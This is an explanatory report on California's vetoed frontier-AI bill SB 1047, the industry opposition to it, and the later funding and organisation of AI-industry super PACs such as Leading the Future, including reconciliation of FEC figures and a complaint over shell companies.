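# Industry political spending against state AI safety laws since California's SB 1047

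## What was SB 1047, and why was it vetoed?

SB 1047 (Senate Bill 1047) was a 2024 California bill that would have imposed legal safety duties on the companies that train the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. Both chambers of the legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Over the next two years, the investors and companies that had opposed the bill paid for election campaigns, lobbied against other state bills and sought federal action to override state AI laws.

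Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and statutes mostly identify them by the amount of computation used to train them. The companies that train them are called frontier developers. In 2024 no federal statute governed these companies' safety practices, so a California law would have mattered well beyond the state. Brice (2024) wrote in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that the bill would have set a de facto national standard. In his veto message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) wrote that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

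### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning it trained the model further on new data, also fell under the act if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. These were high thresholds in early 2024. Encode Justice, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, told legislators that no public model had yet reached the main one, according to the committee papers in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024).

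The duties depended on the definition of "critical harm", which covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did what would be a serious crime if a person did it; and other harms of comparable gravity. The definition did not cover harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or more familiar complaints about AI, such as biased decisions or lost privacy.

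Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down promptly, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the company would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check compliance. The company also had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety. The shutdown duty covered training runs and copies under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded and ran themselves. This exclusion mattered to developers who release their models openly.

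The bill would have required the developer, before releasing the model, to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. From 1 January 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the developer would have had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

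The bill would have protected employees and contractors who took concerns to the attorney general or the state labor commissioner. This protection was broader than the rest of the bill because it also covered warnings about dangerous models below the size threshold.

The attorney general would have enforced the bill by suing developers. Civil penalties could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model at the $100 million threshold. Those penalties would have applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For other violations, such as a missed audit that caused no harm, the developer would mainly have risked a court order.

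A frontier rule is binding if it places a legal duty on frontier developers and backs the duty with penalties or orders. Weak binding rules require disclosure, such as publishing safety plans or reporting incidents. Strong ones require outside audits, or let officials order changes to a model or stop it. SB 1047 was a strong rule because it required audits, and its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models also went well beyond disclosure. Unlike a licensing system, it did not require an official to approve a model in advance. The developer made its own judgement, filed its first statement within 30 days after release, and might then have to defend that judgement in court.

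### From introduction to the governor's desk

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) shows that the bill already had its basic design by 2 April. It would require safeguards from developers and from those who sell them computing power, create a state body to oversee them, and set up a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and start-ups. Few legislators opposed it at first. LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) lists a 32–1 vote in the full Senate on 21 May, followed by Assembly committee votes of 8–0 in June and 9–1 in July.

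Wiener then rewrote many of the bill's enforcement provisions in amendments of 15 August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, describes the changes. The largest cut was the Frontier Model Division, a planned state office that would have reviewed developers' certifications, accredited auditors and charged fees to fund itself. Its most important tasks, including updating the compute threshold and issuing safety guidance, went to the existing Government Operations Agency, under a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. Executives no longer risked prosecution for perjury over their compliance filings. The amendments also limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent risk and dropped rules that would have made developers and cloud companies charge uniform prices.

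Developers also no longer had to give "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. They instead had to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law, which is based on what a reasonable person would have done in the same position. The legislature's digests, reproduced by CalMatters, show that the ban on release became weaker too. It had applied where there was an unreasonable risk that a model "can" cause critical harm, and was changed to apply where there was an unreasonable risk that it "will".

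Some changes made the bill stricter. The same digests show that the first compulsory audits were brought forward from 2028 to 2026, and Calvin lists a new duty to publish protocols and audit reports. Overall, the changes still favoured the companies. Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, quoted Wiener's view that they met the core concerns of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and of many others in the industry.

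The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). (Ghaffary (2024) reported 41 to 9 that evening, probably from a count taken before other members had added their votes.) Some Democrats, including Jacqui Irwin and Evan Low, voted no, while the Republicans Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron voted yes. The Senate had to vote again because the text had changed, and it agreed by 30 to 9, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Only one senator had voted against the bill in May, even though it was stricter then.

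Newsom vetoed the bill a month later, and the legislature did not override the veto. An override requires two thirds of each chamber, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had passed the Senate with enough votes to override, but it was six votes short in the Assembly.

### Supporters, opponents and lobbying

The bill's official sponsors were Encode Justice, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and Economic Security California Action, a group concerned with concentrated corporate power. In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, Senator Scott Wiener's office advertised the support of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers. Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains frontier models, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also backed the bill.

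Trade associations led the early opposition. The April committee papers list the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress among the opponents. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) notes that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had joined the opposition by the end. Several Democratic members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi, had also joined, as had prominent researchers including Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li.

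In the committee papers, the Chamber of Progress argued that the bill would entrench the largest companies and leave fewer newcomers to compete with them. A coalition that included the Association of National Advertisers argued that California would add to a patchwork of inconsistent rules while federal agencies were already working on standards. Wiener responded to worries about innovation by saying that only a handful of developers would have any new duties, and that those duties followed practices the leading companies had pioneered. The bill's thresholds support his claim about the number of developers, but they don't resolve the coalition's objection, which would apply to almost any state law on frontier models, however narrow.

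Brice described an intense lobbying campaign, but California's disclosures don't show how much it cost. Employers of lobbyists report their total spending each quarter and the bills they tried to influence, but not how much they spent on each bill. A company's quarterly total therefore combines its spending on SB 1047 with the rest of its state lobbying.

### Newsom's reasons, set against the text

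Newsom objected to the bill's design, not its aim. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, called for clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors, and rejected the view that California had no role in regulating a technology with national security implications. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

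Newsom's main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models turned out to be just as dangerous. He described the bill's coverage correctly, and the text offered only a partial remedy. From 2027 the Government Operations Agency was to update the compute threshold every year, but the $100 million floor was fixed in the statute and adjusted only for inflation. The agency therefore could not have extended the law to a cheap new model, however dangerous. Newsom's claim about a false sense of security is a guess that the bill's text can neither confirm nor refute. His objection is also odd in a veto that industry welcomed, since the obvious fix is a law that covers more companies.

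Newsom also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. This was because it regulated the developer of a model, not the hospital or bank that later used it. Wiener saw this as an advantage because companies that only built applications would have had no new obligations. The two men were describing different dangers. A rule about sensitive data protects a patient from a bad decision, but it does little about a model that can help someone make a pathogen, a danger that doesn't depend on who the model's ordinary customers are.

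The claim that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system fits the text least well. The bill's protocol, audit and shutdown requirements did apply to a covered model regardless of what people used it for, but the care it required was against mass casualties and half-billion-dollar damage. Building a customer-service chatbot on such a model would have created no separate duty.

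Newsom wrote that any framework had to keep pace with the technology, but the bill was much more adaptable than he implied. He didn't mention its provisions for yearly revision of the compute threshold, yearly state guidance, and a yearly review by each developer of its own protocol, or its instruction to consider industry practice and the advice of the federal AI Safety Institute. The dollar thresholds and the definition of critical harm were fixed, apart from inflation adjustments.

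Newsom had a stronger case when he asked for rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. The bill's threshold of 10^26 operations matched the reporting threshold in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and exceeded the computing power used to train any public model at the time, but nobody had derived it from observed harm. The agency would have had to consider the computing power behind models identified as dangerous, but only when it revised the threshold. But a rule meant to prevent a first catastrophe cannot rest on data from earlier ones, and Newsom had accepted that the state should not wait for one. He and Wiener disagreed about how much evidence the state needed before it regulated, and Newsom did not say in his message how much would have been enough.

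Newsom's stated reasons don't show how much the industry's campaign influenced him. CalChamber (2024) was blunter than he had been, saying in a statement thanking him for the veto that the bill would have stifled innovation and put California's lead in AI at risk. On the day of the veto, he also announced that his administration had enlisted leading figures in the field to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). He signed SB 53, a lighter successor, exactly one year after the veto.

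### Terms for the fight that followed

Companies and advocates fought over SB 1047 mostly by lobbying officials already in office. The later conflict was also over who would hold office and whether states could legislate on AI at all.

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, including money from corporations. It may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them, and it must disclose its donors. It typically pays for advertisements, mailings and similar material that support or oppose a named candidate. When this spending isn't coordinated with any campaign, it is called an independent expenditure. In races for Congress and the presidency, committees report these expenditures to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), so the public can see who paid, how much, and which candidate the money supported or opposed. State races have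 their own disclosure rules.

A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the federal tax code, is a nonprofit that may lobby freely and do some political work without publishing its donors. It can also give to a super PAC, whose filings then list the nonprofit, so the original donors may stay unknown.

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Under the US Constitution, federal law is supreme where the two conflict, and SB 1047 included a clause saying it would not apply to the extent that federal law preempted it. The effect of preemption depends on its form. A federal floor sets a national minimum and lets states adopt stricter rules, while a federal ceiling forbids stricter rules. In the debates over AI, a moratorium is a federal ban on making or enforcing state AI laws for a set number of years. Congress can pass a moratorium without adopting a safety standard, which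 would leave developers with neither the state rules nor a federal replacement until the ban expired.

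## Who carried the opposition forward after the veto, and with what arguments?

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm, is the clearest link between the fight over SB 1047 and the election spending that followed. It campaigned against the bill in 2024, and in August 2025 it helped launch Leading the Future, the largest super PAC network opposed to strict AI regulation. Meta also opposed the bill and later set up its own super PAC. OpenAI's role is less clear, because its president gave money to Leading the Future and its policy chief advised the network, but the company says it has given nothing. For Google, the start-up incubator Y Combinator and the trade associations, continued opposition is mostly inferred from their interests.

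### What the bill's opponents did next

On 2 August 2024 Jaikumar Ramaswamy, chief legal officer of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), sent Wiener a 14-page letter listing seven faults in the bill, including vague definitions, criminal penalties for false certifications and thresholds that could come to cover start-ups (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). That December Martin Casado, a partner at the firm and a particularly forceful public critic of the bill, said he was tired of venture capitalists leading the conversation about regulation, as Brice reported in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation* (2024). But eight months later Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, said it would use Leading the Future to support politicians who understood the promise of AI, according to Fortune (2025).

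Meta and Google both sent Wiener letters of concern in 2024. ThePrint reported that Meta warned the bill could make California unfavourable to AI development and deployment. According to Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*, Meta announced a year later that it would spend tens of millions of dollars through a California super PAC on candidates who favoured lighter regulation of technology, especially AI. This stated aim was much wider than frontier models. Moore does not name Google among the backers of Leading the Future.

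Y Combinator doesn't appear there either. In 2024 it wrote an open letter against SB 1047 that more than 140 technology companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. One of the letters it organised warned that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", a claim that *Lies and deception*, a critical essay on the investors' campaign, calls flatly untrue. a16z was more careful in its letter. It conceded that perjury requires wilful conduct, but argued that executives would still struggle to certify uncertain risks under threat of prosecution.

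NVCA (2024), the venture capital trade association, told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that SB 1047 could stifle innovation and harm California's economy. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) urged Newsom to veto the bill, which it considered premature and a duplicate of federal work. Both are permanent lobbies that oppose many kinds of business regulation, so their opposition to later AI bills is weak evidence of a campaign that began with SB 1047.

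Ron Conway, a prominent Silicon Valley investor and Democratic donor, broke with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, in the summer of 2024. He had given it $500,000, but objected when it bought $12 million of advertising for the Republican challenger to Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Moore reports that Conway sent the founders of a16z an angry email about it. A year later he was helping to fund Leading the Future alongside them. The donors had repaired their alliance, but this doesn't show that Conway gave because of SB 1047.

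### What Lehane and Vlasto brought from crypto

Talks between McCune and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, preceded the launch of Leading the Future. Lehane had worked in the Clinton White House and led policy at Airbnb before he helped set up Fairshake, to which a16z was one of the largest donors. He joined OpenAI in early 2024 and took over its global policy work that August, according to Lapowsky's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*. OpenAI told her that it had opposed SB 1047 before he officially took the policy role. He was already at the company by then, but the dates don't show that he originated its opposition.

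The evidence for his part in Leading the Future is stronger. Lapowsky reports that the founders created it with his input and modelled it on Fairshake. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* adds that people in AI policy circles believe he picked Josh Vlasto to help lead it, and that neither OpenAI nor the group denied this when asked. This is much weaker evidence than the reports of his input.

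Vlasto had been a spokesman for Fairshake since 2023, and before that a press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to New York Governor Andrew Cuomo. He runs Leading the Future with Zac Moffatt, the head of a Republican digital firm. Together they can work in both parties, as Fairshake did. They also adopted Fairshake's combination of federal and state super PACs with 501(c)(4) nonprofits, and planned candidate scorecards like those of a crypto advocacy project.

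Fairshake's advertising rarely discussed crypto. White points out in *I'm launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics* that its Ohio ads promoted Brown's opponent on manufacturing jobs and immigration. Lehane also said in a talk at Amherst College that critics should face some consequence for their opposition, at least having their motives and backers exposed.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) concludes that the AI donors closely followed the crypto model. White found seven races during the 2026 primaries in which the Republican arms of Fairshake and Leading the Future both spent money, always for the same candidate. She thinks this is unlikely to be a coincidence. The two networks shared donors and an adviser, which could explain the pattern without a joint plan for each race.

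### OpenAI and its president

In a letter to Wiener about SB 1047 on 21 August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, supported the aim of safe development but argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models (OpenAI, 2024). This was a retreat from May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a licensing regime to the Senate. Some OpenAI staff disagreed with Kwon's letter and signed an open letter to Newsom in early September supporting the bill. Kwon told staff that they were free to sign.

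Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $25 million to Leading the Future with his wife, Anna. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* states that the couple acted in a personal capacity, and that the company neither directs the network nor has visibility into its operations. White's tracker lists $37.6 million under OpenAI, but it counts contributions from executives as well as companies, so the figure doesn't contradict the company's statement that it has made no such donations. Lehane's advice is harder to separate from OpenAI, since he ran its policy team at the time.

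Rozen reported in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (2026) that in October 2026 OpenAI's executives were calling for federal safety rules while Leading the Future spent millions on candidates who opposed restrictions. Greg Brockman, the OpenAI president who funds the group, had also signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump that committed OpenAI to work with independent auditors. These positions are less contradictory than the headline suggests, because a donor can favour voluntary audits, or a light federal law, and still oppose the binding audits that SB 1047 would have required.

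Many OpenAI employees were not persuaded by the distinction between the company and its president. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal messages to describe how they pressured Brockman. According to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), he told staff that he had no plans to give the network a second $25 million and that the matter had become "so much of a distraction".

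### Anthropic's break with the other laboratories

Anthropic initially criticized SB 1047. In July 2024 it offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it, objecting mainly to the proposed Frontier Model Division and to enforcement before any harm had occurred. After the August amendments, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom on the same day that OpenAI wrote to Wiener. He said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this (Anthropic, 2024).

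Amodei's letter favoured SB 1047 with reservations, but it didn't ask Newsom to sign the bill. Amodei valued the requirement that companies publish their safety protocols and be honest about them, because nothing then stopped a company from making misleading statements about its own tests. He also thought the bill would encourage better protocols by making their quality relevant to liability. But he worried that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm occurred, that the audit rules were ambiguous, and that the deadlines for reporting incidents were too short. He partly blamed the bill's supporters for the scale of the opposition, since they had been slow to remove unnecessary burdens.

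The split widened once the companies and their executives began to fund political groups. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit in the rival network that favours stronger safeguards. According to a spokesman for the group quoted in CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), the money was restricted to educating the public on AI policy. Brad Carson, who leads the group, said employees of OpenAI and Google had donated too. White suspects that Anthropic wants rules that disadvantage its competitors. That is possible, but SB 1047 would have put the same duties on every developer of a covered model, including Anthropic.

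### The patchwork argument

Opponents of a patchwork of state laws argue that a developer trains a frontier model once, offers it across the country, and cannot easily build a different version for each state. If several states set their own thresholds, audit rules and deadlines, the developer has to satisfy them all, so the strictest state sets policy for people who have no vote there. Opponents also argue that the cost of following dozens of laws is harder for a small company to bear than for a large one.

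Andreessen Horowitz made a constitutional version of this argument. Under the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that limits state interference with interstate trade, courts can strike down a state law whose burden on that trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. The firm argued that SB 1047's burdens were tremendous and its benefits "essentially nil", but the size of the benefits was itself in dispute. The recent Supreme Court case it relied on, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), also left California's restrictions on pork sales in place. The firm also objected, more practically, that the draft didn't require a developer to have any connection to California, which a short amendment could have fixed.

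The best reply to the patchwork argument is that states can copy one another. New York's frontier safety bill, the RAISE Act, became substantially similar to California's SB 53 after Governor Kathy Hochul obtained changes to it. Lapowsky notes that Lehane praised her for harmonising the two. Companies of this size can manage two similar laws. The next state may not follow the same model, so the worry is still reasonable, but it supports a national standard rather than a moratorium without one. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, told CNBC that there was bipartisan disapproval of "preempting with nothing".

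### Start-ups, open models, China and Congress

Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047 would reach start-ups, which have little money for lawyers, and noted that many had raised well over $100 million to train models. However, the bill's test was whether a company spent more than $100 million on computing power for one model, not how much it had raised. The firm counted three existing models above the lower threshold for fine-tuning, from Google, Meta and probably OpenAI. It also compared the bill to 1990s export controls on supercomputers, which would now cover smartphones. That comparison works for the threshold for computing operations but not for the $100 million floor, because a model that became cheap to train would fall outside the law. The firm was right that the draft had no cost floor for fine-tuned models, and the final text included one of $10 million.

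The objection about open models is harder to answer. Their developers publish the weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run and modify it. Opponents feared liability for what other people did with such models (Fortune, 2024). The bill's final text excluded copies outside the developer's control from the shutdown duty, but it still required reasonable care before release, and developers cannot take back published weights. Supporters can answer that an irreversible release calls for more care beforehand. This is a good reason to require such care, but it implies that the bill would have burdened open developers more. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called the whole package the "bare minimum" and stressed that it contained no licensing regime.

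a16z argued that Chinese companies were catching up quickly and that this was the worst time to impose unproven burdens. McCune similarly warned in 2025 that bad policy risked ceding the future of AI. The strength of this argument depends on how much the rules would slow American developers, which neither a16z nor OpenAI estimated in its letter. Anthropic expected SB 1047 to cover it but thought the burden was feasible, and noted that OpenAI and Google already had similar safety policies. The bill would also have required developers to protect their models from theft, which should appeal to anyone worried about a foreign rival. a16z cited decisions by Apple and Meta in the European Union as evidence that companies withhold products from strict jurisdictions, but its source on Apple attributed a possible delay to a law on large technology companies, not to an AI safety rule.

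OpenAI made the fullest case for leaving regulation to Congress. It argued that states would dilute federal agencies' expertise on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons by competing for the same few specialists. It also cited Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, who opposed the bill in a letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Amodei agreed that the federal government might in theory be the better regulator, but he doubted that Congress would act in time because he thought serious misuse was possible within one to three years. He suggested that California could draw on federal guidance.

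OpenAI's own examples of progress in Congress support his doubt. The three bills it named would have backed the federal AI Safety Institute, widened access to research computing and funded AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have placed a safety duty on a frontier developer. Almost two years later, CNBC still thought AI legislation was unlikely to pass that year. A state legislator in 2024 had little reason to expect Congress to act soon, though Congress may still be the right regulator.

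### From a flawed bill to a national framework

Much of the criticism in the summer of 2024 concerned the bill's wording. NVCA objected to it "as currently written" on 6 August, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce still objected to it "as drafted" on 22 August. Between those letters, Wiener's amendments dropped the perjury penalties and the "reasonable assurance" standard, both of which a16z had criticised. Amendments could not satisfy any opponent who thought California should not regulate frontier models at all.

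OpenAI took that position six days after the amendments. Wiener responded that its letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI objected to giving the attorney general and a state board enforcement powers, but not to the rules themselves. Andreessen Horowitz had also already gone beyond criticising the draft, arguing that American law normally regulates technology when it reaches consumers, not during development.

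The argument against a patchwork of state AI laws predated the veto but became more prominent in 2025. Fortune reported that both a16z and OpenAI had supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws, and Vlasto and Moffatt presented Leading the Future as an answer to the patchwork. By July 2026 Vlasto was more flexible. He told CNBC that the network wanted a "broad, national, consistent framework" but was not against state laws, and he cited its support for the final RAISE Act.

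By then OpenAI was also working state by state, which its top strategist called "reverse federalism". Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, argues that the real dispute is over which level of government decides. That argument fits OpenAI's 2024 letter well but explains less of what Leading the Future did in New York. The network accepted a state law once Hochul had weakened the bill's reporting duties and penalties, and it spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, the assemblyman who had pushed for the stronger version.

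## How are the AI super PACs funded and organised?

The a16z founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, along with Greg and Anna Brockman, gave almost all the money that Leading the Future's super PACs have reported. Public First, the rival network, gets most of its election money through a nonprofit that doesn't name its donors. Meta pays for its own committees, which work mainly in state races. Leading the Future and Public First both announce much larger totals than their federal filings show, and public records account for only part of the difference.

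### How a donation moves through Leading the Future

Leading the Future is the name of both the network and its lead committee, a super PAC that collects the large donations. That committee passes money to Think Big, which spends in Democratic races, and to American Mission, which spends in Republican ones. The lead committee buys no candidate advertising itself.

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), its filing for 2025, lists the first large gift on 22 August 2025, when a16z's management company gave $25 million. The filing credits half to each of a16z's founders, Andreessen and Horowitz. Perplexity, an AI search company, gave $100,000 the same day. Greg and Anna Brockman each gave $12.5 million on 12 September. Leading the Future's next filing lists another $25 million from a16z on 11 February 2026, again split between the two founders. These gifts total $75.1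 million.

Two smaller donors gave directly to the party arms. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, reported that Ron Conway gave Think Big $500,000 and that a company of Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale gave American Mission $250,000. The three committees therefore took in $75.85 million from outside the network, 99 percent of it from the two a16z founders and the Brockmans.

Money that Andreessen gave in August 2025 stayed in the lead committee's account until at least 15 December, when the committee sent $5 million to each party arm. It sent each arm another $5 million on 24 February 2026. According to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, the committee sent $10 million more to each in the second quarter, bringing the total to $20 million per arm. Each arm then paid companies to produce and place advertisements, and told the FEC which candidate each advertisement supported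 or opposed. Nobody can match a particular donor to a particular advertisement because the gifts were mixed in one account, though this hardly matters with so few donors.

A third arm, Building the Future, began advertising only in mid-October 2026. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page of White's tracker Tech Influence Watch, describes it as a committee for candidates who favour data centres. The committee spent $2.5 million, all in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. The tracker lists no receipts for it. The money probably came from the rest of the network, but voters who saw the advertisements had no list of donors to check.

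The network's nonprofit, Build American AI, is a 501(c)(4). Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported at the group's launch that it would run issue ads promoting the industry's agenda in Congress and the states. The lead committee had given it $500,000 on 9 October 2025. NOTUS appears to put this gift at $5 million, but the filing lists a single payment of $500,000. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* also reports $500,000 and notes that nobody outside the group knows whether AI companies or executives have also given to it directly.

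An issue advertisement can name a candidate and praise or criticise the candidate's record on AI. As NOTUS explains, if the advertisement avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the nonprofit running it only has to report its total fundraising to the Internal Revenue Service once a year. Leading the Future used this route for state politicians. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online spending tracker, records that in May 2026 the network endorsed 16 Republican state legislators in eight states and supported them with "paid awareness campaigns" through Build American AI. The network did not disclose the amounts. Because state legislators vote on state AI bills, this spending is the part of the network's total most closely tied to those bills, and it is also among the hardest to measure.

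The lead committee spent only about $539,000 on its own running costs in 2025. It paid roughly $386,000 of this to one firm, Prusik Partners LLC, for management consulting, legal fees, travel and other services. Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, complained that these payments hide the identity of the network's consultants. The filing names only Prusik for that work, although it separately lists a pollster, a law firm and a compliance firm.

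### Reconciling $140 million with $80.8 million

In April 2026 the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. White's tracker counts $80.8 million in contributions and $37.3 million in independent expenditures across 50 races. White warns in *Tech Influence Watch* against adding contributions, cash and spending together, because they are the same money at different stages.

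| Figure | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Announced by the network, April 2026 | More than $140 million | All affiliates, including the nonprofit, and probably some pledges |
| Receipts in White's tracker | $80.8 million | Receipts of the federal super PACs, apparently with one $5 million transfer counted twice |
| Receipts without that transfer | $75.85 million | Money from outside donors to the federal super PACs |
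| Independent expenditures | $37.3 million | Advertising and similar spending for or against named federal candidates |

The tracker's total is $5 million too high because it counts a transfer between committees twice. It adds $75.1 million for the lead committee, $5.5 million for Think Big and $250,000 for American Mission. NOTUS reported that Think Big's $5.5 million consisted of $500,000 from Conway and $5 million from the lead committee, which the first figure already includes. Without the transfer, the total is $75.85 million. Citation Needed's *Networks*, an earlier page of the same tracker, gave $75.8 million in July. Duong, a researcher who studied crypto and AI super PACs, also listed only $500,000 as raised by Think Big and put transfers in a separate column.

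Most of the $75.85 million can be accounted for. The party arms and Building the Future spent $37.3 million on races. The network still had about $34 million in cash in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. The lead committee also sent $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state-level committee, and $500,000 to Build American AI. These sums total $74.8 million, and overheads would account for much of the rest. This accounting is approximate because the committees earned interest and spent some of their October cash before the election.

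That leaves a gap of at least $64 million between the announced total and the contributions in federal filings. Money for the nonprofit or state committees could explain some of it. Pledges could explain the rest, since a network can announce them immediately, but a super PAC reports a contribution only when it receives it.

The dates suggest that pledges made up a large part of the announced totals. When Leading the Future launched in August 2025, Fortune reported a figure of $100 million, but the lead committee had received only $25.1 million by then. At the end of the year, the network announced that it had raised $125 million and had $70 million in cash. Its three federal super PACs had taken in only $50.85 million and held just under $50 million. About $20 million in cash must therefore have been elsewhere, most likely with the nonprofit or state committees. The remaining $54 million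 or so of the $125 million had either left those other accounts within five months or not yet arrived.

The February gift also suggests that the network's announced total includes commitments. a16z gave $25 million, but the total rose from $125 million to "more than $140 million". If the first figure had counted only money already received, the second should have been at least $150 million, so the first probably included some of a16z's gift. Tech Oversight raised the same possibility in April, when it asked whether the donation was additional. The filings don't show how much of the remaining gap consists of unpaid pledges and how much went to Build American AI. Since the $140 million is the network's account of its own resources, the $37.3 million is the better measure of what the industry spent on federal candidates.

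### The complaint about two Delaware companies

The party arms name the companies they pay, but most of the names give very little information. On 5 May 2026, Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the FEC accusing Think Big and American Mission of using shell companies to conceal who was doing their work (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*).

According to Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, Think Big had reported paying over $6.4 million, or 96.8 percent of its disbursements, to Lantern Production Consultants LLC, and American Mission had reported paying over $4.1 million, or 94.4 percent, to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. It adds that both companies were formed on the same day, a few weeks before the super PACs began spending millions on advertising. Bloomberg Government's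 *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reported that both companies were registered in Delaware and gave mail centres as their official addresses.

Campaign Legal Center argues that federal law requires a committee to disclose the subcontractors behind a shell company and what they did. The case therefore depends on whether Lantern and Summit Ridge are real businesses that deal with the super PACs at arm's length. The centre infers that they are not, because they are new, have no public presence and supposedly provide a wide range of services. This is good reason for suspicion but not proof, since a new company can legitimately hire others to do its work. The centre suggests that advertising firms may want to hide their work against AI regulation from the public, and that firms that normally serve one party may not want to be linked to a network that helps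 both.

The complaint involved about $10.5 million. By late October, payments to newly created Delaware companies had passed $30 million, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of The Intercept's analysis. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment. The $30 million figure is plausible because Think Big and American Mission have together spent about $35 million on races and had paid these companies for nearly everything.

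If the allegation is correct, the arrangement hid who received the money but not who gave it. Public First's party arms, by contrast, reported payments to firms such as Bryson Gillette and SRCP Media, but the original source of most of the money these arms received is unknown.

### Public First and its unnamed donors

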